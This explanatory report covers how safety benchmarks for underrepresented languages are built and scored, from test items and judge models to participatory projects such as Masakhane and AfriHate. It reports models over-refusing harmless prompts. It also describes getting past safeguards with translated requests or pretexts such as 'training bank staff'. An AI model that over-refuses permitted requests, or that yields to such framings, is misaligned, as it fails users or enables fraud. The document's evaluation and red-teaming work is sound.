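# Who builds AI safety benchmarks for underrepresented languages, and how to do it well

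## Safety benchmarks and the languages they leave out

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with scoring rules, for measuring how safely an AI model behaves. Most items are requests that a model should refuse, such as help with a fraud or a leaflet that incites violence against a neighbouring group. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside researchers run them to compare models. Most benchmarks began in English, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have none. Even a multilingual safety benchmark usually covers only 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief by the leading AI developers' industry body on weapons and hacking risks.

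### One test item, from prompt to score

An invented item for a Swahili safety benchmark consists of a prompt, a harm category (a class of unsafe content) and an expected response. The prompt, in Swahili, asks the model to write a text message that looks as if it came from a mobile-money company and gets the reader to send back their PIN. The harm category is fraud, and the expected response is a refusal.

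To run a safety benchmark, a tester sends each prompt to the model and saves the answer. A person or a program then uses the scoring rules to label the answer safe or unsafe. For example, if a prompt asks for a scam message and the model writes it, the answer is unsafe. If the model declines, perhaps adding advice on how to spot such scams, the answer is safe. If 200 harmful prompts produce 30 harmful answers, the harmful-answer rate is 15%. Papers usually call this figure the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, even when the "attack" was a plain request with no trickery. Somebody also has to decide how to count deflections, which are answers that neither refuse nor help, usually because the model didn't understand the prompt.

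A model that refused everything would have a harmful-answer rate of zero, so a careful builder also includes harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. In our case, a user asks for a text message warning her grandmother never to send anyone her PIN. A model that declines to write it is over-refusing. If it declines 10 of 50 such prompts, its over-refusal rate is 20%, which makes a low harmful-answer rate much less impressive.

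Reading thousands of answers takes people and time, so many teams use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 1.9 million answers in ten languages. To check the judge, two of the authors labelled 300 answers and agreed with it 93 to 97% of the time on whether an answer was safe. This agreement is reassuring, but native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The checkers relied on Google Translate for the other foreign languages, including Swahili and Javanese, so the check is weakest for some of the languages where it is most needed.

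A guard model is a separate model inside a finished product that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block the unsafe ones. A guard model in front of our Swahili assistant might have stopped the PIN request before the assistant received it. Testers can benchmark the guard model on its own by comparing its label for each prompt with the label the item's author gave. This is worth doing because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, when a product fails outside English it is often unclear whether the model, the filter or both are at fault.

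*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages and scores each answer in two steps. A keyword filter and a small language model first check whether the tested model refused. If it didn't, OpenAI's moderation service and several guard models judge whether the answer was unsafe. *LinguaSafe* also assigns every prompt one of four severity levels and uses the lowest level, harmless prompts that look risky, to measure over-refusal.

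### Why an English score does not carry over

A language model gets most of its ability in Swahili or Bengali from pretraining, when it learns from an enormous amount of text in many languages, much of it from the web. Safety training comes later and uses a far smaller set of example refusals and human ratings of better and worse answers. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) explains that this safety material is predominantly English. A model may therefore know enough Swahili to write the PIN message but have learned to refuse it only from English examples. Whether it also refuses in Swahili depends on how similarly it processes the two languages internally, which an English score doesn't measure.

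The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, writes that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, where it does, reaches only a handful of languages with plenty of data. The position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* describes the same lag from outside the Forum: safety work in other languages tends to come later, with translated data, fewer human raters and less red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

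Safety training in more languages has had limited success. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trained a model on safety data translated into various languages. The training lowered the rate of harmful answers in languages with plenty of data, but brought little or no improvement in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and reports that several of them trace the problem to pretraining. If the model saw too little of a language at that stage, later safety training has little to build on. However, a model that can't refuse reliably in Wolof because it has seen hardly any of the language also can't give very useful criminal advice in it. The risk is presumably greatest in languages where the model is fluent enough to give harmful help but has had too little training to refuse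 reliably.

Early studies found a large safety gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% for high-resource ones (cited in Lemofouet et al.). Deng and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and found harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (also cited in Mustafa and Wu).

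Results from 2026 are messier. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models, which anyone can download, on 200 harmful prompts in English and on versions of the same prompts across 60 languages. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated (average) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
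| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Choosing by English scores alone would favor Olmo over Llama, even though Llama is safer in most of the other languages. GPT-OSS stays safe in every language tested but refuses nearly a third of the harmless prompts. The last column may overstate how often models refuse harmless prompts, because when Neuwinger and colleagues showed a sample of prompts to safety experts who spoke the languages, the experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Qwen does well on all three measures, so a gap between languages is not inevitable.

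Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues ran the MultiJail prompts on 61 configurations of closed commercial models and found that 22 of them failed most often in English. The results differed by model family. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, while xAI's Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali requests doesn't explain Grok's difference, because the team found incomprehension in only about 2% of cases. The count of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, since a configuration is one model at one setting for randomness, and all 16 Grok configurations are included. But on a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations also failed most often in English, this time with fewer Grok configurations among them and some GPT ones. It is reasonable to guess that an untested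 model will be less safe outside English, but the model still needs to be tested.

A model can score well on translated prompts and still give dangerous advice in the language itself. GPT-OSS-20B scored well, at 0.4%, but when Isa Inuwa-Dutse tested it in Hausa in 2025, it recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Lemofouet and colleagues cite this example. A list of harmful requests first written in English is unlikely to include it.

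### Three ways for a language to go short

A language is underrepresented if it has little training data, few tests or few research institutions behind it, however many people speak it. Papers usually call such languages "low-resource", a term that covers problems needing different remedies. Mustafa and Wu, who scored 37 benchmarks on how they were built, distinguish three kinds of scarcity.

Data scarcity is a shortage of training text. Researchers commonly measure it by a language's share of web archives or its number of Wikipedia articles. They class Bengali as low-resource on this measure, although it has some 230 million native speakers. Ning and colleagues sort languages by their share of the Common Crawl web archive, and they put Bengali in their lowest group and Czech, which has far fewer speakers, in their highest.

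Evaluation scarcity is a shortage of tests made for a language, and it need not coincide with a shortage of text. Bengali is relatively well served because local efforts have produced safety benchmarks for it, and Mustafa and Wu count it with Arabic and Indonesian among the languages with the most locally written test material. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, have almost no such material. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's collection, 7 mainly target low-resource languages. For African languages, Lemofouet and colleagues list three benchmarks, one of which mainly tests truthfulness.

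Institutional scarcity is a shortage of research groups, trained data labelers, and speakers involved in the project. It explains much of the other two scarcities, because the languages with good local tests tend to be those an institution has funded. It is also the slowest to fix. A funder can commission a thousand Ewe prompts this year, but if nobody in an Ewe-speaking country is employed to maintain them, the benchmark will become outdated and no one will replace it.

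Safety research has, if anything, become more concentrated on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the yearly surplus of English-only papers over all others had grown from 5 to 83. English came up about ten times as often as Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of text and many universities. Half of the English-only papers don't mention which language they studied. The review also found only five developers that had reported multilingual safety training.

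### Which African languages count as "ready"

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and no one will build safety benchmarks for all of them soon. Somebody has to choose. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, set out to say which languages should come first. Several of them belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, supported the project with a grant. They sorted 58 languages into three groups and put all the rest into a fourth:

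| Group | Languages |
|---|---|
| Fully ready (15) | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Mostly ready (10) | Bemba, Rundi, Swati, Tsonga, Tswana, Tumbuka, Tunisian Arabic, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging (33) | Bambara, Ewe, Ganda, Kikuyu, Lingala, Moroccan Arabic, Tigrinya, Wolof and 25 others |
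| Foundational support needed | All other African languages, for example Wolaytta and Tigré |

Azime and colleagues judged which languages were "ready" by comparing them on four criteria: how much text each has in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages; how well Google's Gemini translates into it from English or French; how many people speak it; and whether any country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. None of these measures safety, so "ready" does not mean that models behave safely in the language, or that anyone has tested whether they do. The policy criterion is an odd addition to the other three, since only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have such a policy, and no country where Ganda is spoken is among them.

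The line below the third group is even cruder. It depends on FLORES-200, a set of test sentences for machine translation in about 200 languages, 57 of them African. A language outside FLORES-200 normally goes into the bottom group because there is no common test for comparing it with the rest. Well over nine in ten African languages end up there for this reason. Azime and colleagues made one exception, putting Nigerian Pidgin in the top group and citing its many speakers and how much models transfer to it from related languages, which suggests the rule may misplace other languages too. The count of 58 is also slightly too high, because Central Kanuri and Tamasheq each appear twice, once per script, and Twi, which linguists usually treat as a variety of Akan, is listed separately, one group above it.

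A fair objection to this approach is that it sends benchmarks to the languages that models already handle best. The defence is that a safety test tells you little when the model can barely follow the prompt. When Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, now an older model, in Fon, Tigrinya or Bambara, it often failed to reply in the right language, so a benchmark in those languages would have measured its confusion more than its safety. However, it had the same trouble with Sotho, and both Sotho languages are in the top group. The sorting is a rough guide to where a benchmark is feasible now, but it doesn't show where speakers most need one.

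Anyone who does pick a language and start building has a series of decisions to make, and the early ones narrow the later ones:

1. Who runs the project: one author, a research team or a community of speakers?
2. Who contributes, and who settles what counts as harm?
3. Do people write the test items in the language itself, adapt or translate existing ones, or have a model generate them?
4. What do contributors earn for work that means reading and writing abusive material, and what protects them while they do it?
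5. Who owns the finished benchmark, who may use it, and how much of it stays secret?
6. How far do the scores support the conclusions that people will draw from them?
7. Do developers change anything in response, and how would an outsider find out?

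## Deciding who runs the project: one author, a research team or a community

In every benchmark project, one person or group makes the final decisions, such as whether a joke about a neighbouring ethnic group counts as hate speech when two contributors disagree, or whether to deliver results a month early when a funder wants them. A paper's author list doesn't reliably show who that is. Native speakers wrote, translated or checked items for nearly all the benchmarks below, but projects in which they also helped decide what to test are much harder to find.

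### Builders so far, from one person to 320 contestants

One person can build a benchmark alone, as Faruna (2026) did with *LSR*. Faruna tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses the same harmful requests in English and in four West African languages: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The model refused about 90% of the time in English and 35 to 55% in the other languages, with the lowest rate in Igala. But there were only 14 requests, so each one changes a refusal rate by at least seven percentage points. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* that Faruna also tested only one model, used a program to detect refusals and didn't check whether the model had understood the requests. The lack of a comprehension check is probably the most serious of these gaps. When Anyanwu and Lemofouet's ten-person team,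 led from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, ran 400 prompts on six models, refusals in Yoruba fell as low as 0% because the models couldn't follow the prompts. Confusion may also explain some of the missing refusals in Faruna's results.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), who both work for the software company Oracle, covered 12 South Asian languages in *IndicSafe*, with 500 prompts in each. A team of researchers wrote the prompts in English, and 18 native speakers and reviewers, an average of 1.5 per language, translated and checked them. The reviewers looked at 720 of the 6,000 prompts and replaced 28. They could object to a clumsy or implausible translation, but the harm categories came with the English text.

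A university team can also work from another country. Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), at Northwestern University in Qatar, built *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, a benchmark in Kazakh. A small group of native speakers wrote its 5,717 prompts in the voice of children and teenagers, then translated them into English. Nine of the eleven categories at least partly match those in existing English-language safety tools. The team added the other two, school pressure and family trouble, for young users. The overlap makes the results easier to compare with English ones, but specifically Kazakh harms have no category of their own.

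Microsoft staff built *RTP-LX* (2024), a collection of toxic prompts and model outputs in 28 languages. A company can pay professional translators to adapt each prompt to the language, which few volunteer groups could afford on this scale. It may also sell the kind of model that does poorly on the benchmark, so outsiders have reason to check its results.

In Singapore, a government agency worked with a university on RabakBench, which Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Localization*. It has about 5,300 entries and treats Singlish, the local creole, as a language in its own right. Mustafa and Wu quote F1 scores for Amazon's filter, one of those the team tested, of 66.5% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese. The F1 score falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. A government that finds such a gap can refuse to buy the filter, which gives it a kind of leverage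 over the vendor that no university has.

Prize contests bring in the most people. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, built its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* with Zindi, an online community for data-science competitions. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models, and 4,216 passed the checks for duplicates, quality and reproducibility. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for 69% of the final set. Contestants chose what to write, but they were trying to satisfy a 20-point rubric applied by AI judges. GSMA doesn't say in its announcement who wrote the rubric.

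### How Masakhane worked

Masakhane, the African language-technology network, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning summer school. *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 5 of 2,695 author affiliations at one year's major conferences in the field were African, a situation the network was meant to change. By February 2020 it had 144 participants from 17 African countries and two others, and later that year it had more than 400. The network first worked on machine translation, which has little to do with safety, but its members left an unusually full account of how speakers of a language can run a technical project.

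*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) lists the roles people must fill to build a translation system: writing texts, translating them, selecting them for a dataset, training the models and judging the output. English and French have people in every role who can find each other, but for Fon or Luo some are missing and the rest have never met, so an outsider may end up selecting texts in a language they can't read. The paper proposes filling each role with people who speak the language or come from where speakers live, and having members teach one another where that fails.

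The founders let anyone join, even without a degree or research experience, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university. They recruited at the summer school, at meetups and universities, and later through Twitter, workshops and the press. Some researchers from outside Africa mentored newcomers and learned about the languages from them. Members held weekly video meetings, voted on the agendas and published the notes, so that people could miss a few weeks without dropping out.

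Nobody had a fixed role. Someone who joined because she wanted school materials in her own language might learn to train a translation model, using a ready-made tutorial that ran on free Google computing. Members then submitted their benchmarks to a public code repository, so others knew whom to ask about each one. In total, 33 participants contributed the language pairs they personally wanted.

Both papers list their first author as ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", to represent the whole community. The first paper lists the named authors in random order. The second lists nearly 50 in reverse alphabetical order by first name, which puts Wilhelmina Nekoto first among them, so the paper is usually cited under her name.

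The network published 46 translation benchmarks, mostly from English into 39 African languages. Sixteen of those languages have almost no digital text, and researchers class them as "left behind". Members also gathered material that an outside team would have been unlikely to look for. Nigerian participants translated their own undergraduate theses and religious stories into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

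The best evidence that speakers improved the science comes from a test in which eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages within ten days. The Igbo and Yoruba systems had similar scores on the standard automatic measure, 35 and 39 out of 100, when tested on religious texts. Speakers then corrected the two systems' translations of a COVID-19 survey. The Yoruba needed hardly any changes and scored 86 against the corrected version, while the Igbo scored only 12, a gap that the automatic scores on religious texts had not revealed. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects, because the training text mixed them and the evaluator had to choose among them. Only Hausa had two evaluators, so part of the gap may come from one person being stricter than another.

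It is hard to say how much of this success came from the participatory method, because nobody built the same benchmarks from the top down for comparison. In a voluntary survey that seems to have reached only 37 people, 86.5% of those who answered the question said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators.

### AfriHate: the same approach, with fixed labels

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) applied much of this approach to harmful content. Its first author, Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, also co-wrote the Masakhane paper. The project involved more than 20 institutions and collected tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Mustafa and Wu put the dataset's size at about 75,000 items, but the project's own tables add up to about 90,000. Because the items are tweets, *AfriHate* measures whether a model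 or filter recognises hate speech, not whether a chatbot would refuse to write it.

The usual crowdwork sites had no workers for these languages, so the team trained its own, 3 to 11 per language. It recruited a native speaker to lead each group and check its work. Speakers also supplied the search words for finding abusive tweets. The team then asked social media influencers to have their followers send in more through an anonymous form.

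This local knowledge mattered in Hausa, where most of the tweets that the keywords found were harmless because some words change meaning from region to region. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Someone who knew only one use would have mislabelled tweets from the other region.

The annotators had less say over the labels. The team defined the three classes and the list of possible targets (ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and "other") beforehand and used them for all 15 languages. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. At 0.46, speakers often disagree about what is hateful, and the definition they work from matters a great deal. Muhammad and colleagues published every annotator's individual labels, so others can study the disagreements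 and not only the majority's answer.

### What 37 scorecards show

Mustafa and Wu tried to measure community involvement across the whole field. They scored each of their 37 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, in three groups:

- **Linguistic authenticity:** whether the text comes from native speakers, whether it includes dialects and mixed languages, and how the builders deal with scarce data.
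- **Cultural grounding:** how far the builders adapted the content, where the harm categories come from, and what part the community played.
- **Evaluation transparency:** whether results appear separately for each language, whether anyone measured over-refusal, and how close the test is to real products.

A benchmark's community validation score is 0 if the community had no involvement, 1 if native speakers did some review and 2 if it used participatory design throughout. The 27 safety benchmarks average 0.78, while the ten capability benchmarks, which test general skills such as answering questions, average 1.20. Only two safety benchmarks score 2: *RTP-LX* and BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items. Another 17 score 1, and eight score 0.

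Safety benchmarks may compare poorly with capability benchmarks partly because of the choice of languages. Nine of the ten capability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, while most of the safety benchmarks don't, and a team working on a low-resource language can hardly avoid asking its speakers for help.

Six of the stronger safety benchmarks show how loosely the scores go together:

| Benchmark | Community validation (0–2) | Local harm categories (0–2) | Evaluation transparency (0–6) |
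|---|---|---|---|
| BengaliMoralBench | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| RTP-LX | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| RabakBench | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| AfriHate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SGToxicGuard (Singapore) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AraSafe (Arabic) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

BengaliMoralBench has the highest marks for cultural grounding in the review, but it would give little help to a buyer choosing a filter because it doesn't report results by language or measure over-refusal. The middle score for community validation, a 1, is also too broad. It goes to AfriHate, AraSafe and SGToxicGuard, which Mustafa and Wu present as examples of participatory benchmarks, and also to WildGuard and SALAD-Bench, which are entirely in English.

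The scores are fairly unreliable. One author scored everything, and the other rescored 12 of the benchmarks from prepared summaries, without seeing the original scores. They gave the same score 51% of the time. Their kappa was 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also report that 92% of the scores were within one point of each other, but on a scale of 0 to 2, the only larger gap is between a 0 and a 2. They then rechecked the 48 disagreements against the papers, changed 18 scores and tightened the definitions. They scored only what the papers reported and chose the lower score when a description was vague, so a team that consulted widely but wrote little about it would score badly. The shortage of 2s is probably real, but a one-point difference between two benchmarks doesn't mean much.

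### One author or many?

A project with a single author is quick and cheap. *AfriHate* needed a grant and more than 20 institutions, while one person can start testing a language the day they decide to. Readers also know whom to write to when an item is wrong. For an untested language, a small probe by one careful speaker may be the best first step, if only because it gives a larger team something to check.

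Consistency, the other supposed advantage, is weaker. One person may well apply the same standard to every item, but nobody can tell whether that standard is good. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, reports that one annotator wrote all the prompts and that the main annotator was an undergraduate studying communication. It acknowledges that the prompts may miss differences between regions, generations and online platforms. The lead annotator checked existing labels instead of labelling the items from scratch, so the team couldn't calculate how closely two people would agree.

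Participation helps most obviously with coverage. No single author speaks 15 languages well, and Masakhane reached languages that no funder had asked for because a member wanted them. Participation also catches mistakes, as it did with Igbo and *aboki*. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports the same for Icelandic, where tests that native speakers had worked on were clearly better than unchecked machine translations. However, this evidence supports having speakers read the items, and a single author can hire them to do that.

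Native speakers don't catch every kind of mistake either. Zaghouani and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused only 28.2% of a sample of their Kazakh prompts, which they take as evidence of gaps in its safety. But their printed examples include a child asking whom to tell about wanting to hurt themselves, and another asking what extremism is. A good assistant should answer both. Even if the Kazakh is flawless, the problem is in the scoring, and speakers who only write prompts have no chance to object to it.

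The last consideration is legitimacy. Whoever labels a common phrase as hate speech is judging the people who use it, and those people have a better claim to make that judgement than a stranger does. A developer or a ministry may also find it harder to dismiss a result that speakers from several regions support. This is plausible but untested, and Mustafa and Wu say it is an open question whether better benchmark design makes the systems in use any safer.

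### Participation in name only

Sceptics have long objected that an organisation can invite people to take part without giving them any power. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the classic statement of this objection. It ranks residents' participation in American programmes for rebuilding poor city neighbourhoods on a ladder of eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials use meetings to manage the residents. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), residents can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. Residents share in the decisions or take them over only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

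Nekoto and colleagues use a similar scale from public health research. It runs from crowd-sourcing, where participants only collect data, to "extreme citizen science", where they help define the problem and interpret the results. Much of the work on safety benchmarks is near the crowd-sourcing end. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark in seven African languages, hired two native speakers per language through the freelancing site Upwork to correct translations and judge outputs for a project that others had designed.

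Hiring people to do that is fine, as long as nobody describes it as more than paid work. Sloane, Moss and colleagues made this point about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warns against "participation-washing". Birhane, Isaac and colleagues use Masakhane as one of their case studies in *Power to the People?* (2022). They see promise in it, but caution that powerful organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends.

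The abstract of *RTP-LX* says that the work "follows participatory design practices", and Mustafa and Wu gave *RTP-LX* full marks for community validation. But they scored its harm categories only 1, which on their scale means a Western list with local additions. Speakers may have had plenty of influence over the wording but much less over the harm categories.

There are some good arguments for modest participation. Consultation is enough to catch errors, provided somebody acts on the corrections. Many contributors have jobs and families and would rather be paid for a well-defined task than attend governance meetings. Masakhane allowed for this by letting people come and go.

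Another limitation of the ladder is that it suggests a single community facing a single authority, when a language rarely has just one community. AraSafe drew on 110 native speakers of Arabic in eight countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt. Giving control to "the speakers" would in practice have given it to Egyptians. Elsewhere, the majority might vote to drop the category that protects a minority. More shared control therefore isn't always better, and sharing it requires rules about who takes part in decisions.

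### Three questions to ask of any project

Despite these replies, a vague claim to be "community-led" is still unjustified. The answers to three questions usually show how much power contributors have, and a builder can give them in a paragraph of the paper.

The Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety has seven local harm categories that the standard Western lists lack, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. Builders who want contributors to add such categories have to ask them before anyone writes a prompt. Suppose contributors to a Swahili benchmark want a category for accusations of witchcraft, which can get people killed. If the list came from an English benchmark and the prompts already exist, the contributors are probably too late.

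Projects differ in whether contributors can stop a release. Masakhane's members submitted their own benchmarks, so any of them could have kept one back. A freelancer paid for a batch of corrections normally can't stop the release. The annotators for *TukaBench* agreed in writing to the use of their work in research, which is proper practice, but giving consent at the start is not the same as being able to veto the release later.

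The power to refuse a funder is the rarest one a community can have, and published accounts seldom mention it. The Lacuna Fund, whose founders include Google's charitable arm, funded *AfriHate*, and OpenAI gave Masakhane free use of its models. In 2020, a Google Cloud grant paid for some of Masakhane's translation work. Nekoto and colleagues describe votes on meeting agendas, but none on money. Support from a company doesn't make a benchmark biased, but readers will want to know who could have refused it if the benchmark tests that company's models.

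A project can still produce a good benchmark if the answer to all three questions is no, but it should describe its speakers as translators or annotators and name the people who made the decisions. The first answer is the easiest to change to yes. Even a single author can send a draft list of categories to a few speakers from different regions and promise in writing to add any they find missing or publish the reason for leaving them out.

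## Choosing contributors and settling what counts as harm

Writing the earlier Swahili fraud prompt well, with its request for a text message to trick people out of their mobile-money PIN, takes four kinds of knowledge. A Swahili speaker can tell whether the prompt sounds like something a person would type. Someone who lives in Kenya knows which company the message should imitate and what its real messages look like. A fraud investigator knows what scammers are doing this year, which may no longer involve asking for a PIN. Someone with practice testing models knows that a model will probably refuse the blunt request but may comply if the user says it's for training bank staff. Hardly anyone has all four, so a project has to decide which to recruit for and which it can teach.

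### Recruiting for four kinds of expertise

Language proficiency is the easiest criterion to recruit for, but recruiting mainly for it can produce a narrow group of contributors. For *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025), a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute asked data vendors in Egypt and Syria to hire proficient Arabic speakers from various countries. Of the 110 participants, 97 came from Egypt or Syria, including 74 from Egypt. Five of the eight countries represented had only one participant each. All 110 participants had a university degree.

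Over three months they wrote more than 120,000 prompts on twelve suggested topics, including grammar, sport and safety. The team labelled a random tenth, 12,141 prompts, and found 1,258 harmful ones. The printed examples include how to open a parked car without a key and how to kill someone without being suspected. Native speakers wrote these questions, but nothing in them is specific to Egypt or Syria. Only 22 prompts asked for misinformation, where local knowledge might have mattered more.

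*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) fixed its regional mix in advance by setting up four regional teams, each with its own leader, to cover standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Moroccan and Algerian dialects. Candidates had to pass a test of their fluency and their ability to tell harmful content from harmless content. Quotas like these would have limited the tilt towards Egypt in AraSafe, although they leave out the Gulf.

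Speaking a language also doesn't mean knowing every country where people speak it. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead authors as the readiness report, hired three annotators and a coordinator for each of ten African languages, all living in the country concerned. For Swahili that country was Kenya. But the Swahili scenarios, which a language model wrote, also cover Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and one is about fake fundraising for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma. The Swahili annotators rated 100% of the scenarios as culturally authentic. They may well be right, but a resident of Goma would be a better judge of the fundraising scenario.

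For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) chose contributors mainly by where they lived. The team, led from Google DeepMind, wanted to find harmful outputs from text-to-image models. It avoided capitals and big technology hubs and worked with universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Cape Coast in Ghana and Kano in Nigeria. At least 524 students took part. They learned about AI safety in online workshops, then tried out prompts based on local metaphors and symbols at campus events. In Nigeria, some participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. Over 12 weeks, the students collected 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image, and lecturers checked the submissions.

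The team compared these with the results of Adversarial Nibbler, an open online contest that had used the same interface and drawn more than half its participants from North America. Surprisingly, only about 58% of the local students' prompts contained a culturally specific term, compared with 74% in the online contest. The local prompts covered a wider range of subjects, including food, rituals, law and everyday social life, while the contest's references leaned towards art. As Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge, the participants were young, educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours, and all the training materials were in English. People from other backgrounds, such as market traders in Kano, might have flagged different pictures.

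Google's Amplify Initiative recruited contributors for their professional knowledge. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with Makerere University in Uganda that brought in doctors, nurses, teachers, lawyers, bankers, religious leaders and human rights advocates. The paper lists five countries: Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. (UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that reuses some of the queries, adds South Africa.) The professionals trained in workshops and on an Android app. The app let them write queries only after they had finished the training, and warned them when a query was too close to an existing one. The pilot's 155 contributors wrote 8,091 queries.

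The best of these queries show why a project would recruit local contributors. One from Uganda repeats a belief that men can't catch HIV if they have sex standing up, which a Ugandan nurse may have heard from patients but a professional tester in California almost certainly hasn't. But over 60% of the queries are in English, with the rest divided among six African languages, so the collection represents African concerns better than it does African languages.

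Professionals are also hard to recruit. Experienced professionals were too busy, so the team turned to people with an advanced degree and at least three years of work experience, and the quality of the queries dropped slightly. The project trained 259 people, so about 100 of them have no query in the dataset. Anyone planning a similar project should budget for that.

Skill in testing models is the expertise that projects most often try to teach, with mixed results. Some of Amplify's professionals struggled with ideas such as implicit bias, and Rashid and colleagues concluded that videos weren't enough and that people needed to practise in person. Several of the printed queries are hardly attacks. One, from Ghana, describes a girl whose wheelchair can't get up the stairs to her classroom and asks whether the government can do more for disabled children. Any decent model would answer that safely.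 By contrast, the GSMA contest attracted people who enjoy breaking models, whether or not they knew anything about fraud or medicine.

Teaching a nurse to probe a chatbot is probably easier than teaching a tester what Ugandan patients believe. A small project could recruit for residence and professional knowledge, test applicants' language skills, and pair each professional with someone who has attacked models before. None of these projects tried such pairs, so this is a guess, but the pairing would address the most visible weakness in each project.

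### Where the categories come from

Contributors write for a list of harm categories, and the easiest way to get one is to import an existing list. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, uses the categories of MLCommons, the industry consortium. Mustafa and Wu note that nobody checked these categories with speakers of the languages. An imported list makes scores comparable across languages, which helps a company that sells one product in 40 countries.

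Harm categories developed for one language may not work in another. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, dropped its "Sensitive Topics" category because the right answers to political questions differed systematically between the two languages. Other projects make only cosmetic changes. CultureGuard, a multilingual guard model, replaced American social security numbers with Indian Aadhaar numbers but kept the Western list of harms.

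AfriGuard adapted existing lists and recorded where each category came from, which few benchmarks do. Its builders began with JailbreakBench, an English benchmark, and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. They then met two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa and drew on two of those experts' publications. The result is ten categories:

| Category | JailbreakBench or company policies | African governance sources |
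|---|---|---|
| Criminal activity and exploitation | Yes | |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | Yes | |
| Intellectual property | Yes | |
| Violence and physical harm | Yes | |
| Political and societal manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy and data misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual and exploitative content | Yes | Yes |
| Unsafe or high-risk advice | Yes | Yes |
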